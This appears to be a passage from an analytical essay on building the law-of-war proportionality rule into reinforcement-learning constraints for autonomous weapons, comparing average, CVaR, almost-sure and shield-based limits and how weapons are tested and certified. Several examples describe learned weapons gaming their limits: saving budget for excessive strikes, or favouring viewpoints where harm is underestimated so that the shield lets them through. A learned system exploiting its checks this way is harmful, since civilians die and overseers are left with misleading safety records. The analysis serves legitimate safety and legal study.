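The earlier example with four kinds of opportunity shows how much this matters. Suppose each limit applies to the deaths expected at the moment of attack. The average limit is one death per mission. The chance constraint allows an attack with more than two expected deaths on at most 1% of missions. The CVaR limit requires the worst 1% of missions to average at most two expected deaths. The table gives the share of D opportunities that the best policy attacks.

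| Limit | A to D equally likely | D in 0.1% of missions, A in the rest | A to D equally likely, but D has 1,000 expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 10% | 100% | 0.1% |
| Chance constraint | 4% | 100% | 4% |
| CVaR | 0% | 100% | 0% |

When the four kinds are equally likely, the CVaR limit produces the lawful policy, which attacks A, B and C but never D. As with an average budget of 0.75, this works only because the designers already knew which attacks were lawful and set the limit at two deaths to match C. When D is rare, the CVaR limit fails as completely as the average limit, because the worst 1% of missions is one tenth D and nine tenths A, which averages one death, below the limit of two.

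CVaR is still an average, but over far fewer missions. If no other attack causes harm, this CVaR limit permits an attack with 1,000 expected deaths as long as the opportunity arises in at most one mission in 50,000, compared with one in 1,000 under the average limit.

A CVaR limit also adds no penalty for harm outside the worst missions, because max(0, C − η) is zero for every mission below the cut-off η. In the earlier radar example, if one death does not put the mission among the worst 1%, the weapon kills the passer-by instead of waiting.

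Designers could instead apply CVaR to individual strikes. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) applies it to a quantity measured at each step, such as a robot's speed, rather than to a mission's total. For a weapon, this would limit the average harm of the worst 1% of strikes. The weapon could still carry out a very harmful strike and comply with the limit if such strikes were rare enough.

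### Training against rare events

CVaR limits are also harder to train for. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) notes that the CVaR of a whole run does not break down into a CVaR problem for each step. Whether a strike helps put a mission among the worst depends on what happens during the rest of the mission. Data are scarce too, since only ten of 1,000 simulated missions belong to the worst 1%.

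Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, avoid relying on those few missions. Their method, Canary, uses the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the cost across all missions. Cantelli's inequality states that, for any margin *m* above zero,

P(C ≥ μ + *m*) ≤ σ² / (σ² + *m*²).

With a margin of seven standard deviations, the right-hand side is 1/50, or 2%. A policy whose mean cost is at least seven standard deviations below the cap therefore meets a 2% chance constraint, whatever the distribution of costs.

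Tangri and Calliess tested Canary on three simulated tasks with a tolerance of 2%, training it 30 times on each. Its average violation rates late in training were 0.2% for a walking robot with a limited battery, 1.1% for a robot navigating around hazards and 1.6% for a small grid of icy tiles. A competing method based on CVaR averaged 3.8%, 1.5% and 2.0% on the same tasks. Canary was the most reliable method tested, but it failed to meet the tolerance in 8 of its 90 training runs, four on the hazard task and four on the icy grid.

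Canary's caution reduced its reward. On the walking task, it received a reward of 81, compared with 123 for the CVaR method and 1,321 for a method with no safety limit. On the navigation task, it received 4.0, compared with 6.4 and 69.0.

The inequality does not guarantee most of these results. The Cantelli condition requires the cap to be at least seven standard deviations above the mean, and every training run on the walking and navigation tasks ended without meeting it. The cap was typically 6.1 standard deviations above the mean for walking and 5.0 for navigation. The low violation rates on those tasks are measurements and could change in a different environment.

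Assuming a normal distribution would have been much worse. Tangri and Calliess calculate that, on the walking task, one with the same mean and standard deviation would predict about one violation for every two million that occurred. An armed force that certified a weapon on that assumption could mistake a risk of one in 500 for one in a billion.

Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics used for rare events, offers a better model of the worst costs. Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, fit a separate curve, the generalized Pareto distribution, to the amounts by which costs exceed a threshold:

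P(excess ≤ x) = 1 − (1 + *k*x/*b*)^(−1/*k*),

where *k* controls how quickly large values become rare and *b* sets the scale. Their method, EVO, requires the mean cost plus a high value from this curve to stay within the limit. It also replays the most extreme missions more often during training, so that the program learns more from them.

With a limit of 25, Gao and colleagues report that EVO had no violations on several motion-control tasks, and none on the navigation tasks after it first met the limit. But their charts plot average costs and their guarantee of zero violations concerns the expected cost, so neither shows that each mission stayed below 25. The theory describes amounts above a very high threshold, while EVO sets the threshold at the mean. In their main experiments, they fitted the curve to only 20 samples. With so few, the accuracy of an estimate for a one-in-a-thousand disaster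 depends almost entirely on whether the curve has the right shape.

### Almost-sure limits on a mission's total

An almost-sure limit allows no exceptions, however rare. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) compares it with an average limit in a very small example. At each step, a system goes left or right. Going left earns one unit of reward, causes one unit of damage and lets the system choose again. Going right ends the mission.

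If total damage may never exceed five, the best policy goes left five times and then right, so every mission causes exactly five units. If damage only has to average five, Castellano and colleagues use a policy that ignores the past and goes left with a fixed probability *p*. The expected number of left moves is *p*/(1 − *p*), which equals five when *p* is 5/6. A mission exceeds five units if the system goes left at least six times in a row, which has a probability of

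(5/6)⁶ ≈ 0.335.

About a third of missions therefore cause more than five units of damage. One in six causes none, and about one in 38 causes 20 or more.

The average limit does not force this variation. The policy that always goes left five times also averages five units of damage and earns the same reward, so the average limit gives the training program no basis for selecting it over one that varies.

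To go left exactly five times, the system has to remember how much damage it has done. Without a memory, the only safe policy is to go right immediately and earn nothing. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, supply this memory by adding the remaining budget to the state. Leaving out discounting, the budget z starts at *d* and changes after each step:

z₀ = *d*, zₜ₊₁ = zₜ − cₜ.

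The policy also receives z, so it can become more careful as the budget runs out. If z falls below zero, the program replaces the normal reward with a large penalty. Sootla and colleagues prove that if the penalty is infinite and some policy can avoid it, the best policy for this new problem is also the best under the almost-sure limit. The rest of the training method can stay the same, so developers can add the budget to almost any existing algorithm.

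In practice the penalty must be finite. When Sootla and colleagues tested different penalties on a balancing task, raising the penalty from zero to 100 reduced the number of unsafe runs, but values of 10,000 and above produced new ones, which they attributed to numerical problems. Every test run stayed within the budget on a simpler pendulum task, while a few exceeded it on a more complex navigation task. A CVaR limit at 1%, which they tried as an approximation of the almost-sure limit, could leave many more runs over budget.

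Tests cannot confirm that a policy complies with probability one. Sootla and colleagues ran most of their policies on 100 test missions each. A policy that broke its limit on 3% of missions would still have about a 5% chance of completing all 100 without a violation.

Using this method, Sootla and colleagues trained one policy with budgets drawn at random between 5 and 100, and it then worked with different budgets without further training. A commander could therefore set the budget for each mission at activation, instead of accepting one the designers chose years earlier.

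However, a cap on total deaths in a mission still lets a weapon make room for an excessive attack by forgoing a lawful one. Suppose the cap is ten deaths and the weapon meets an opportunity of kind C and then one of kind D, with deaths exactly as predicted. If it attacks C, two people die, and the eight deaths left under the cap are too few to allow an attack on D. If it spares C, all ten remain available for D. Attacking only C earns six points and attacking only D earns 20, so a weapon that expects to meet D learns to give up the lawful attack and carry out the excessive one.

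*From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a threshold for each action, based on the remaining budget, the number of steps left and other information about the situation. If the threshold were the budget divided by the steps left, a budget of ten deaths with five steps left would allow two per step. After three steps without harm, it would allow five. Such a threshold spreads the harm more evenly, but earlier restraint still makes a later strike permissible.

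Unlike an average limit, a cap on the total does not let one mission pay for another, although each new activation renews the budget.

Researchers have also studied "anytime" constraints, which require the running total to stay within its budget at every step with probability one. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) notes that this work includes both algorithms and proofs of computational difficulty. For deaths, an anytime constraint is the same as a cap on the final total, because the number of dead never falls. It would be stricter if designers credited the weapon for civilians it saved, because later rescues could not make up for an earlier breach.

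### Almost-sure limits at each step

If its caps are set in advance, an almost-sure limit at each step leaves no budget to carry over to later steps. With a cap of two expected deaths, the weapon in the four-opportunity example would never attack D, even when D was rare. If the caps may vary, a commander could lower them when military advantage falls, as it did for the bridge after the brigade had crossed. Wachi and colleagues give the example of a speed limit that changes along a road.

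An almost-sure limit usually caps the harm that actually occurs, whereas proportionality depends on the harm an attacker should expect. Such a limit therefore rules out any strike that has even a tiny chance of exceeding it. Suppose a guided bomb aimed at an isolated radar has a one-in-a-million chance of going astray and hitting a house where four people live. A cap of two deaths would forbid the strike, although hardly any lawyer would call it disproportionate. A weapon that obeyed such a cap could rarely fire near people.

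Castellano and colleagues' method shows that this kind of limit depends only on whether harm is possible, not on how likely it is. For each action, the method calculates the smallest budget that would cover the worst possible course of events, assuming the system chooses as safely as it can afterwards. The system may take the action only if its remaining budget is at least that large. Damage with a probability of one in a million therefore counts the same as certain damage.

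This makes the safe actions easier to learn, because the program has to discover which events can happen but not how often. The number of samples it needs for each action in each state is

N ≥ (1/μ) × ln(2S²A/δ),

where μ is the lowest probability of any event that can happen, S the number of states, A the number of actions and δ the accepted chance of missing something. With 100 states, five actions and a δ of 1%, the program needs about 1,600 samples if no possible event is rarer than one in 100. If some are as rare as one in a million, it needs about 16 million.

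With fewer samples, the program may treat a rare disaster as impossible. A weapon trained on a small simulation could therefore strike freely while appearing to meet the cap with probability one. A larger simulation would reveal more ways for each strike to go wrong, so the same cap would forbid more strikes, including lawful ones.

Designers could avoid this by applying the almost-sure limit to the harm expected from each strike, calculated before the weapon fires. The risk of a stray bomb would then count as 0.000004 expected deaths, and the weapon could attack the radar.

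## A limit on every decision, and when an average can equal it

An almost-sure limit on the harm expected from each strike still doesn't account for military advantage. The proportionality rule compares expected harm with that advantage, so a formal version of the rule needs a limit on expected harm that rises and falls with the advantage.

### The rule as a formula

Let I be the information available when the weapon either attacks or holds fire. Let H be the number of civilians the attack would kill, which stands in here for all incidental harm, and let m be the military advantage the attacker can expect, given I. The ceiling K(m) is the largest number of expected deaths that would not be excessive for that advantage. The rule then becomes a per-decision constraint:

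E[H | I] ≤ K(m) whenever the weapon attacks.

Suppose a lawyer would accept up to eight expected deaths for the 20 points that an opportunity of kind D offers. Then K(20) is 8, and attacking D, with ten expected deaths, breaks the rule no matter how often D arises or what the weapon did on earlier missions. For the bridge, the limit is lower once the brigade has crossed, because m falls from 30 to 1.

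Wachi and colleagues compare seven limits, and the closest to the proportionality rule is the almost-sure limit at each step with a cap that may vary. For proportionality, the cap would vary with expected advantage.

Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, propose a similar test for a hypothetical targeting system. An attack passes if its incidental harm divided by its military advantage, *m*, is at most a threshold *p*. This makes the ceiling on harm a straight line, K(*m*) = *p* × *m*, although legal judgements need not follow one ratio. The ratio is undefined when the advantage is zero, but multiplying both sides of the test by *m* fixes this and gives such an attack a ceiling of zero.

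Training can reward a weapon for not checking who is near a target if I contains only what the weapon already knows. Suppose destroying a truck is worth ten points and the limit is five expected deaths. Half the time, eight people are in a nearby shed, and an attack would kill them all. Without a check, the expected number of deaths is four, so the attack complies. After a check, the number is either eight or zero, so the weapon can attack only when the shed is empty. It then earns five points per truck on average, while a weapon that never checks earns ten. To prevent this, the information in I must include whatever a reasonable attacker would have found out, in line with the standard in the Galić judgment.

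### Why an average of zero means never

An average limit can reproduce this rule exactly in one case, when the designers give every lawful attack a cost of zero and every excessive attack a positive cost, and set the budget to zero.

Let Z be the total cost of a mission. Z is never negative, so a policy that meets the budget has E[Z] = 0. Markov's inequality then gives, for every *k* above zero,

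P(Z ≥ *k*) ≤ 0/*k* = 0.

This holds for *k* = 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and any positive cost is at least as large as one of these numbers, so the probability that Z is positive is zero. Since costs cannot cancel, Z is zero only if every attack on the mission costs zero. The weapon therefore carries out no excessive attack, with probability one. Conversely, a policy that never carries out an excessive attack has an average cost of zero. The two requirements permit the same policies, so they have the same best policy.

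Castellano and colleagues use the same step in a proof about almost-sure limits. Their damage signal is one when a system exceeds its remaining budget and zero otherwise. They replace the requirement that the signal never equal one with the requirement that its expected total be zero. The resulting problem has an ordinary average limit, so they can apply existing theorems to it.

The proof requires costs that cannot be negative. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Confidence-Based Filters* (2022) points out that negative costs at later steps can compensate for a large cost at an earlier one. If the designers recorded the cost as expected deaths minus the ceiling, an attack three deaths below its ceiling would have a cost of −3 and could offset an attack three deaths above its ceiling, even with a budget of zero. Recording max(0, E[H | I] − K(m)) instead prevents this.

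The cost must also be computed from expected deaths, not from the deaths that occur in the simulator. Suppose an attack has a 10% chance of killing ten people and its ceiling is five deaths. Its expected harm is one death, so it is lawful. But if the cost were computed from simulated deaths, one attack in ten would exceed the ceiling by five, the average cost would be 0.5, and a zero budget would forbid the attack.

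A zero budget on civilian deaths themselves would be even stricter. In the four-opportunity example, the weapon could attack only A and would earn 2.5 points per mission, compared with 6 under the lawful policy. The equivalence therefore holds for an average limit on breaches of the law, not for one on civilian harm, so someone has to judge which attacks are excessive before the training program can count them.

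A zero budget on breaches removes two defects of ordinary average limits. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) shows that when the permitted risk is zero, at least one best policy makes no random choices, and the best policies do not depend on how often the system starts in each situation. The weapon would therefore refuse D whether it arose in a quarter of missions or in one in a thousand. Discounting does not weaken the limit either, because a discounted sum of non-negative costs is zero only if every cost is zero. But the guarantee covers only situations that can arise in the designers' model. If no simulated mission can include a crowded market, the average limit does not constrain what the weapon would do there.

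### The multiplier at a zero budget

Slater's condition fails here because no policy can commit fewer than zero breaches, so the zero-gap theorem of Paternain and colleagues does not apply. The usual bounds on the multiplier, in *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024) and in the work of Ding and colleagues, also fail because they divide by the margin below the budget, which is zero here.

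Problems with finitely many states and actions still have a finite multiplier. Their expected rewards and costs are weighted sums over occupation measures, which makes them linear programs, and a linear program with an optimal solution has no duality gap even without Slater's condition. In the four-opportunity example, suppose each attack on D costs one unit and all other attacks cost nothing. The highest value of the Lagrangian is then

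D(λ) = 6 + max(0, 20 − λ)/4.

When λ is 20 or more, this equals 6, the reward of the lawful policy. At λ = 20, attacking D and holding fire score the same, and above 20 holding fire scores better.

Massiani and colleagues prove a more general result for systems whose actions have predictable effects and in which failure, once unavoidable, comes within a bounded time. If the penalty for failure is above some finite threshold, every best policy avoids failure whenever possible and earns the most reward that a safe policy can earn. They expect similar results for systems with chance events, as long as some policy can rule out failure.

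With a budget of zero, training also doesn't swing back and forth as it did for the delivery robot, because each update adds η times the average cost to λ and never subtracts anything. If λ starts at zero, η is 10 and the weapon attacks D whenever it appears, each round adds 2.5. After eight rounds λ is 20, and one more round of attacks takes it to 22.5. The weapon then stops attacking D, and λ stays at 22.5.

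However, λ rises only when breaches occur in the simulated missions. If a rare excessive attack worth 30 points never came up in training, it would still score 7.5 at a λ of 22.5, and the weapon would carry it out. Designers could instead set λ by hand above the largest possible gain, including later rewards. If an excessive attack earned 20 points and made it possible to earn 30 more, λ would have to exceed 50.

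Small changes to the reward can require a much larger penalty. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. When it was rewarded only for reaching its target position at rest, any positive penalty for failure was enough. When it was rewarded for being near the right height at any speed, the penalty had to be 111 times the reward for a single step. Designers who add bonus points to speed up a weapon's training could raise the penalty they need without noticing.

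Very large penalties can discourage exploration and make the calculations unstable. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty is enough when a neural network represents the policy. A change that improves the network's behaviour in one situation can alter its behaviour in others, so the policy may still breach the limit occasionally, however high the penalty.

### Attacks just above the ceiling

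A cost equal to the number of expected deaths above the ceiling penalizes worse breaches more, but it barely penalizes attacks that are only slightly excessive. If an attack worth 20 points exceeds its ceiling by 0.01 expected deaths, the penalty is 0.01λ, and λ must be above 2,000 to deter it. For an excess of 0.0001 expected deaths, λ must be above 200,000.

When there are only finitely many kinds of attack that exceed their ceilings, one of them has the smallest excess, and a large enough λ stops the weapon from carrying out any of them. When the excess can take any value above zero, no single λ does this. Suppose attacks worth 20 points exceed their ceilings by amounts spread evenly between zero and one death. The weapon carries out every attack whose excess is below 20/λ. Raising λ from 200 to 2,000 cuts the share it carries out from 10% to 1%, but no finite λ cuts it to zero.

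*Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) replaces the single multiplier with a separate one for each state. The multiplier is zero where the constraint makes no difference, finite where the constraint only just holds, and infinite where the system cannot comply. For a weapon, the multiplier could be above 2,000 in the situation with the tiny excess and far lower elsewhere. But the training program would have to learn a multiplier for every situation, including rare ones.

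A flat cost of one unit per excessive attack is simpler. Any λ above 20 then deters every excessive attack worth up to 20 points, even if its excess is only 0.01 deaths. But if λ is too low, the size of the excess makes no difference. At a λ of 22, the weapon would carry out an excessive attack worth 25 points whether it exceeded the ceiling by 0.01 deaths or by 1,000. Designers could instead set the cost at one unit plus the excess. The attack with the smaller excess would then incur a penalty of about 22 points and still go ahead, while the one with the larger excess would incur about 22,000 and be deterred.

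### What a small positive budget permits

If the four kinds of opportunity are equally likely, a budget of 0.01 excessive attacks per mission allows the weapon to attack D 4% of the times it arises. Over 1,000 missions, that is ten excessive attacks, with 100 expected deaths. If D arises in no more than one mission in 100, the same budget allows the weapon to attack it every time.

A positive budget also brings back the ties that affected the delivery robot. When D arises in a quarter of missions, the multiplier is exactly 20, so policies that attack D always, never or 4% of the time all have the same penalized score. In an example from Massiani and colleagues, such a tie occurs at the same penalty for any small positive permitted risk. At a permitted risk of zero, the designers could remove the tie by raising the penalty, but with a positive budget a higher penalty would rule out the breaches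 that the best policy uses.

### Removing forbidden attacks

Designers can avoid using penalties by removing excessive attacks from the list of actions. In reinforcement learning, a program that does this is called a shield. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a shield as a set of allowed actions for each state, and its shield changes the policy's choice only when that choice is not in the set. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) distinguishes pre-shields, which remove forbidden actions before the policy chooses, from post-shields, which check the choice afterwards and replace a forbidden one with a safe default, which for a weapon would be to hold fire.

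With D off the list, the four-opportunity example becomes an unconstrained problem, and the best policy attacks A, B and C. Raising the reward for D from 20 points to 20 million would not change that policy, whereas a penalty used to deter the attack on D would have to rise with the reward. Massiani and colleagues make the general point that a problem with zero permitted risk reduces to an unconstrained one over the actions that keep the system safe.

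*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the permitted probability of reaching a bad state is zero, a simple shield that uses only the current state can make every policy safe without interfering with policies that were already safe. For any permitted probability strictly between zero and one, there are problems in which no shield can do both.

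The proof uses a five-state example, which translates easily to a weapon. Suppose each mission takes the weapon to one of two villages, with equal probability, and the designers allow a harmful strike on at most half of missions. A policy complies if it strikes in only one of the villages, but not if it strikes in both. When the weapon reaches the first village, the shield has information only about the current mission. If it allows the strike, it must forbid strikes in the second village, which blocks the policy that strikes only there. If it forbids the strike, it blocks the policy that strikes only in the first.

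Whether a strike in one village is acceptable thus depends on what the weapon would have done in the other. The proportionality rule avoids this difficulty because it applies to the strike in each village separately.

As Heck and colleagues note, ordinary shields with zero permitted risk may block most actions, because they reject any action with even a tiny chance of leading to a bad state. Almost-sure limits on actual harm have the same weakness. A shield for proportionality can avoid it by treating the launch of an excessive attack as the bad event, since the shield then tests expected rather than actual harm.

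Programs can also learn which actions to avoid. *Assured RL* (Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada, 2020) describes a program that keeps a table of safety values separate from the rewards. Every action starts at zero. If an action causes damage, its value drops to minus infinity, and the program avoids it from then on. An action that leads to a state with no safe actions left gets the same value. The method needs no penalty weight, but the program has to commit a breach to discover it, so a weapon could learn this way only in simulation.

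*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested pre-shields in small grid worlds where a simulated agent can slip into lava. Shielded agents earned high rewards early in training and had only a few safety violations. An unshielded agent also reached a reasonable reward but kept having violations, so a developer who looked only at its reward could have mistaken it for a safe agent.

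### Why holding fire always complies

Shields for other machines often have to look far ahead. A robot that has rolled off a shelf can do nothing to prevent its fall, so a shield must stop it before it reaches the edge. The proportionality rule restricts only attacks, so a weapon can always comply by not attacking, and its shield only has to refuse each excessive attack as it comes up. The designers must apply the test before the weapon releases a missile, because a missile already in the air will land somewhere.

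*Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2024) notes that real applications commonly have a "do-nothing" policy that violates no constraint. Such a policy is especially useful when data are scarce. *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP* (2022) proves that without Slater's condition, a program learning from data recorded under another policy cannot always ensure zero violations. In the example used in the proof, the program can comply only by working out a hidden fact about each of many states. A weapon that has a reliable ceiling and harm estimate for only some situations could hold fire in the rest.

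The drawback is that the weapon forgoes lawful attacks. A weapon that never fires satisfies the rule perfectly, so perfect compliance is no evidence that the weapon can distinguish lawful attacks from excessive ones.

### Who supplies the ceiling

The zero-budget proof and the shield both take K as given. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) notes that shields allow no violations in theory but often rely on outside knowledge, such as a model of the environment, a predefined safe set or a supervisor. For proportionality, predefining the safe set would mean already having decided which attacks are proportionate.

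Kwik and colleagues divide their hypothetical system into two parts, which makes this dependence visible. The first part predicts the results of each possible attack and scores their harm and advantage. People would label possible results with numbers, and a program would learn to imitate those labels. The second part applies the legal tests as explicit rules, so that people can inspect them. This division is sensible, but it does not determine the labels or the threshold *p*.

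The choice of threshold can determine which attacks are permitted. In the bridge example, the expert who allows 0.1 deaths per point would forbid attacks on B, C and D, while the expert who allows 0.5 would permit all four kinds. A weapon built to either threshold would record no breaches of that threshold.

*Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (2025) treats thresholds as random quantities with fixed averages and uses both pessimistic and optimistic versions of them. Designers could similarly ask many lawyers for a ceiling and use a figure near the low end of their answers. That would reduce the influence of any one permissive lawyer, but more answers would only improve the estimate of what lawyers think, and the lawyers could all be making the same mistake.

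A mistaken ceiling can do more damage than an average limit. If the designers set the ceiling for D at 12 deaths instead of eight, every attack on D has a cost of zero, and the weapon attacks D about 250 times over 1,000 missions. Under an average limit of one death per mission, it would attack D about 25 times.

### Errors in the harm estimate

Errors in estimating harm have similar effects. Suppose the ceiling is five deaths and the software's estimate is always off by two, equally often too high and too low. If an attack has six expected deaths, the software estimates four half the time, and the shield lets the attack through. If a lawful attack has four expected deaths, the software estimates six half the time, and the shield blocks it.

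If the designers know the size of the error, they can require an estimate of three or less. This blocks every attack with more than five expected deaths, but it also blocks half the lawful attacks with more than one expected death. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses data to set how cautious the shield is. It gives each uncertain probability a range and blocks any policy that would be unsafe for some combination of values within those ranges. As the model improves, the shield can allow more. The guarantee holds with high confidence but not certainty.

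Training can make estimation errors more common by rewarding the weapon for finding them. Suppose an attack worth 20 points is expected to kill six people, but from one direction a wall hides some of them and the estimate falls to four. A weapon that approaches from that direction can attack and earn the 20 points, while one that approaches from the other side must hold fire. Training therefore favors the approach with the worse view, even though nobody designed the weapon to evade the shield.

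An armed force that knows its software tends to miss people cannot rely on the software's low estimate, as with any other biased estimate. But the force would not see the problem in its training records. If the program calculates cost from the same faulty estimate, the recorded average is exactly zero even while the weapon carries out excessive attacks.

An average limit on deaths could then serve as a backup, if the designers counted deaths independently of the faulty estimate. Slater's condition would hold for this limit, since a weapon that holds fire causes no deaths, which is below any positive budget. With the mistaken ceiling of 12 and a budget of one death per mission, the best policy would again attack D one time in ten instead of every time.

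## Whether a certified weapon discharges the commander's duty of precaution

An armed force that trains a weapon under an average limit will test it and certify, for example, that it causes at most one civilian death per mission on average. The commander who activates the weapon must avoid disproportionate attacks and also take the precautions that Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires. Commanders owe these precautions even when the harm they expect is not excessive.

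### The duties in Article 57

| Provision | Duty |
|---|---|
| 57(1) | Take constant care to spare civilians during military operations |
| 57(2)(a)(i) | Do everything feasible to verify that targets are military objectives |
| 57(2)(a)(ii) | Take all feasible precautions in choosing means and methods, to avoid or at least minimize incidental harm |
| 57(2)(a)(iii) | Refrain from launching a disproportionate attack |
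| 57(2)(b) | Cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful |
| 57(2)(c) | Give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit |
| 57(3) | Among targets that offer a similar advantage, choose the one that endangers civilians least |

The ICRC defines "feasible" as practicable or practically possible given the circumstances, including humanitarian and military considerations. A commander with ten minutes and a map is therefore required to check less than one with a day and a surveillance drone.

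A certificate of average harm does little to help a commander verify that targets are military, because the average includes deaths from every cause. Even a separate certificate for identification errors can mislead. Suppose a weapon recognizes every tank but mistakes 1% of tractors for tanks. On a test range with 100 of each, it strikes 100 tanks and one tractor. In a farming valley with ten tanks and 1,000 tractors, it strikes about ten of each, so half its strikes hit civilian objects. The commander therefore has to find out what is in the valley. The risk of error also depends on the type of target. In the ICRC's examples, a merchant ship is unlikely to trigger a weapon built to recognize one type of enemy submarine, but fleeing civilians could easily trigger one meant for utility trucks that soldiers have taken over.

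The duty to cancel or suspend an attack applies once it "becomes apparent" that the attack would be unlawful. If a school bus stops beside the target after activation, an operator watching live video can call off the strike. If the weapon has no radio link, its camera may record the bus without anyone learning of it. In that case, it makes more sense to ask whether the commander should have chosen a weapon with a link. Excusing the armed force because nothing had become apparent to anyone would favor weapons that keep their users ignorant. The ICRC similarly holds that the duty to choose means carefully may require choosing a weapon that allows rapid intervention over one that does not. Where intervention is impossible, it wants the weapon to have an effective way to destroy or neutralize itself and a backup that switches it off.

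Autonomous weapons also make it harder to warn civilians. Before a planned strike on a warehouse, an attacker can tell the neighbours to leave, but the user of an autonomous weapon may not know which building it will hit, or when. A warning to an entire district may not help anyone decide where to go. Training under an average limit would not encourage warnings either. They give the enemy time to move the target, which lowers the reward, and if average harm is already below the limit, saving more lives does not raise it.

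The duty of constant care continues between attacks. If earlier missions show that the weapon tends to strike too close to houses, the commander must respond to that information even if average harm is still below the certified figure.

### Minimizing harm and staying under a limit

The duty to minimize harm differs most clearly from a limit on average harm. Suppose a weapon can destroy a fuel depot with either of two missiles. The large missile causes 0.3 expected deaths and earns 10.1 points, because it saves a little time. The small missile causes no deaths and earns 10 points. The limit is an average of one death per mission, and every mission offers this choice.

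Using the large missile every time causes an average of 0.3 deaths per mission. This is below the limit, so the penalty for each death is zero and the best policy is to always use the large missile. Over 1,000 missions, this earns 100 more points than always using the small missile, and kills about 300 more people. The certificate would be accurate, because average harm is less than a third of the limit.

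A lawyer might also find each of these strikes proportionate, because 0.3 expected deaths may not be excessive for 10.1 points. Even a perfect shield against disproportionate attacks would then allow them. But the attacker still failed to minimize harm if the small missile was feasible, and losing 0.1 points by using it hardly makes it infeasible.

Tightening the budget helps only partly. At a budget of 0.15, the penalty is 0.1/0.3, or one third of a point per death, and the best policy uses the large missile half the time. Only a budget of zero would rule the missile out, but it would also forbid lawful attacks elsewhere that cannot be carried out without harm.

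Designers could write the duty as a choice among options instead:

minimize E[H | I, a] over the feasible means a,

where H is incidental harm, I the available information and a the means of attack. They might count any means as feasible if it kept at least 95% of the best available advantage. The small missile would qualify, because 95% of 10.1 is about 9.6. The law sets no such percentage, however, and feasibility also depends on matters such as the danger to the attacker's own troops.

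The weapon can compare only the means it controls. The commander may also be able to send an aircraft, wait until night, or destroy the fuel trucks on an empty road instead of the depot. Article 57(3) would apply to the last option if it offered a similar advantage.

### What trials without a breach can show

Testers could certify how often a weapon breaks a stated rule, as well as how much harm it causes on average. Suppose they run *n* independent trials without a breach. If the true breach rate is *p*, the probability of this result is

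(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If testers see no breach in *n* trials, they can exclude, with 95% confidence, any breach rate that would make such a clean run less than 5% likely. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the highest rate they cannot exclude is roughly 3/*n*. About 3,000 clean trials put the breach rate at no more than 0.1%. With one breach in 3,000 trials, the bound would rise to about 0.16%, and bringing it back to 0.1% would take about 4,740 trials in total, with no further breach. To show that breaches occur in fewer than one mission in a million, the testers would need about three million clean trials.

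The confidence level assumes that the developers have one weapon and test it once. A version with a breach rate of exactly 0.1% has about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a breach. If the developers test 20 such versions and submit any that pass, the chance that at least one passes is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). A commander who sees only the successful test cannot tell how many versions were tested.

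A low rate of harmful missions also does not guarantee low average harm. If nobody dies in 3,000 trials, testers can conclude that at most 0.1% of missions cause any deaths. But if a single mission could kill up to 500 people, the average could still be as high as 0.001 × 500 = 0.5 deaths per mission. Without an upper limit on deaths in a single mission, testers cannot use the trials to put an upper limit on the average.

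The rate in a particular situation can also be much higher than the overall rate. The table shows what we can infer from 3,000 clean trials about situations that make up different shares of those trials.

| Share of trials | Number of trials | Highest breach rate not excluded |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 2% | 60 | 4.9% |
| 0.1% | 3 | 63% |

A commander who knows that a rocket truck is beside a covered market needs the breach rate for markets. If markets made up 0.1% of the trials, the testers have almost no information about that rate. They could run another 3,000 trials beside simulated markets and bring the upper bound on it down to 0.1% as well. This would be more useful than 3,000 more missions drawn at random, but the testers would first have to think of testing markets separately.

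### Conditions that differ from the tests

All these bounds assume that the trials resemble the weapon's actual use. Suppose a weapon always breaks its rule beside a market and never anywhere else, and each trial has a 0.05% chance of taking place beside one. The weapon then has a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without breaking the rule. But the certificate no longer applies if the commander uses the weapon in a town where 10% of missions take place beside a market. It will break the rule in 10% of missions there, a hundred times the certified maximum.

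War also changes conditions in ways that testers cannot sample. The ICRC lists hacking, false signals, deception and unexpected interactions with other weapons, including the enemy's, and concludes that autonomous weapons are inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime. If an enemy learns that a weapon mistakes covered carts for rocket launchers, it can put covered carts wherever a mistaken strike would help it most. The missions are then no longer random draws, because the enemy is choosing the conditions in which the weapon fails.

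A certificate would be more useful to a commander if it listed the tested conditions, such as terrain, weather, time of day and density of civilians. The commander would have to treat the weapon as untested outside those conditions, and someone would still have to compare the list with the place where the weapon will operate. The ICRC expects users to understand how the sensors and the target profile (the pattern of signals that triggers a strike) behave in the actual circumstances, including how darkness, bad weather or enemy countermeasures affect them.

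### Advance instructions and the duty to decide

The ICRC holds that technical features, such as a mechanism that switches the weapon off, and instructions issued before an attack do not on their own satisfy the duty to take all feasible precautions. It infers the point about instructions from the duty to cancel or suspend an attack, which continues after the commander has given the orders. Commanders must also keep their information up to date until the launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack.

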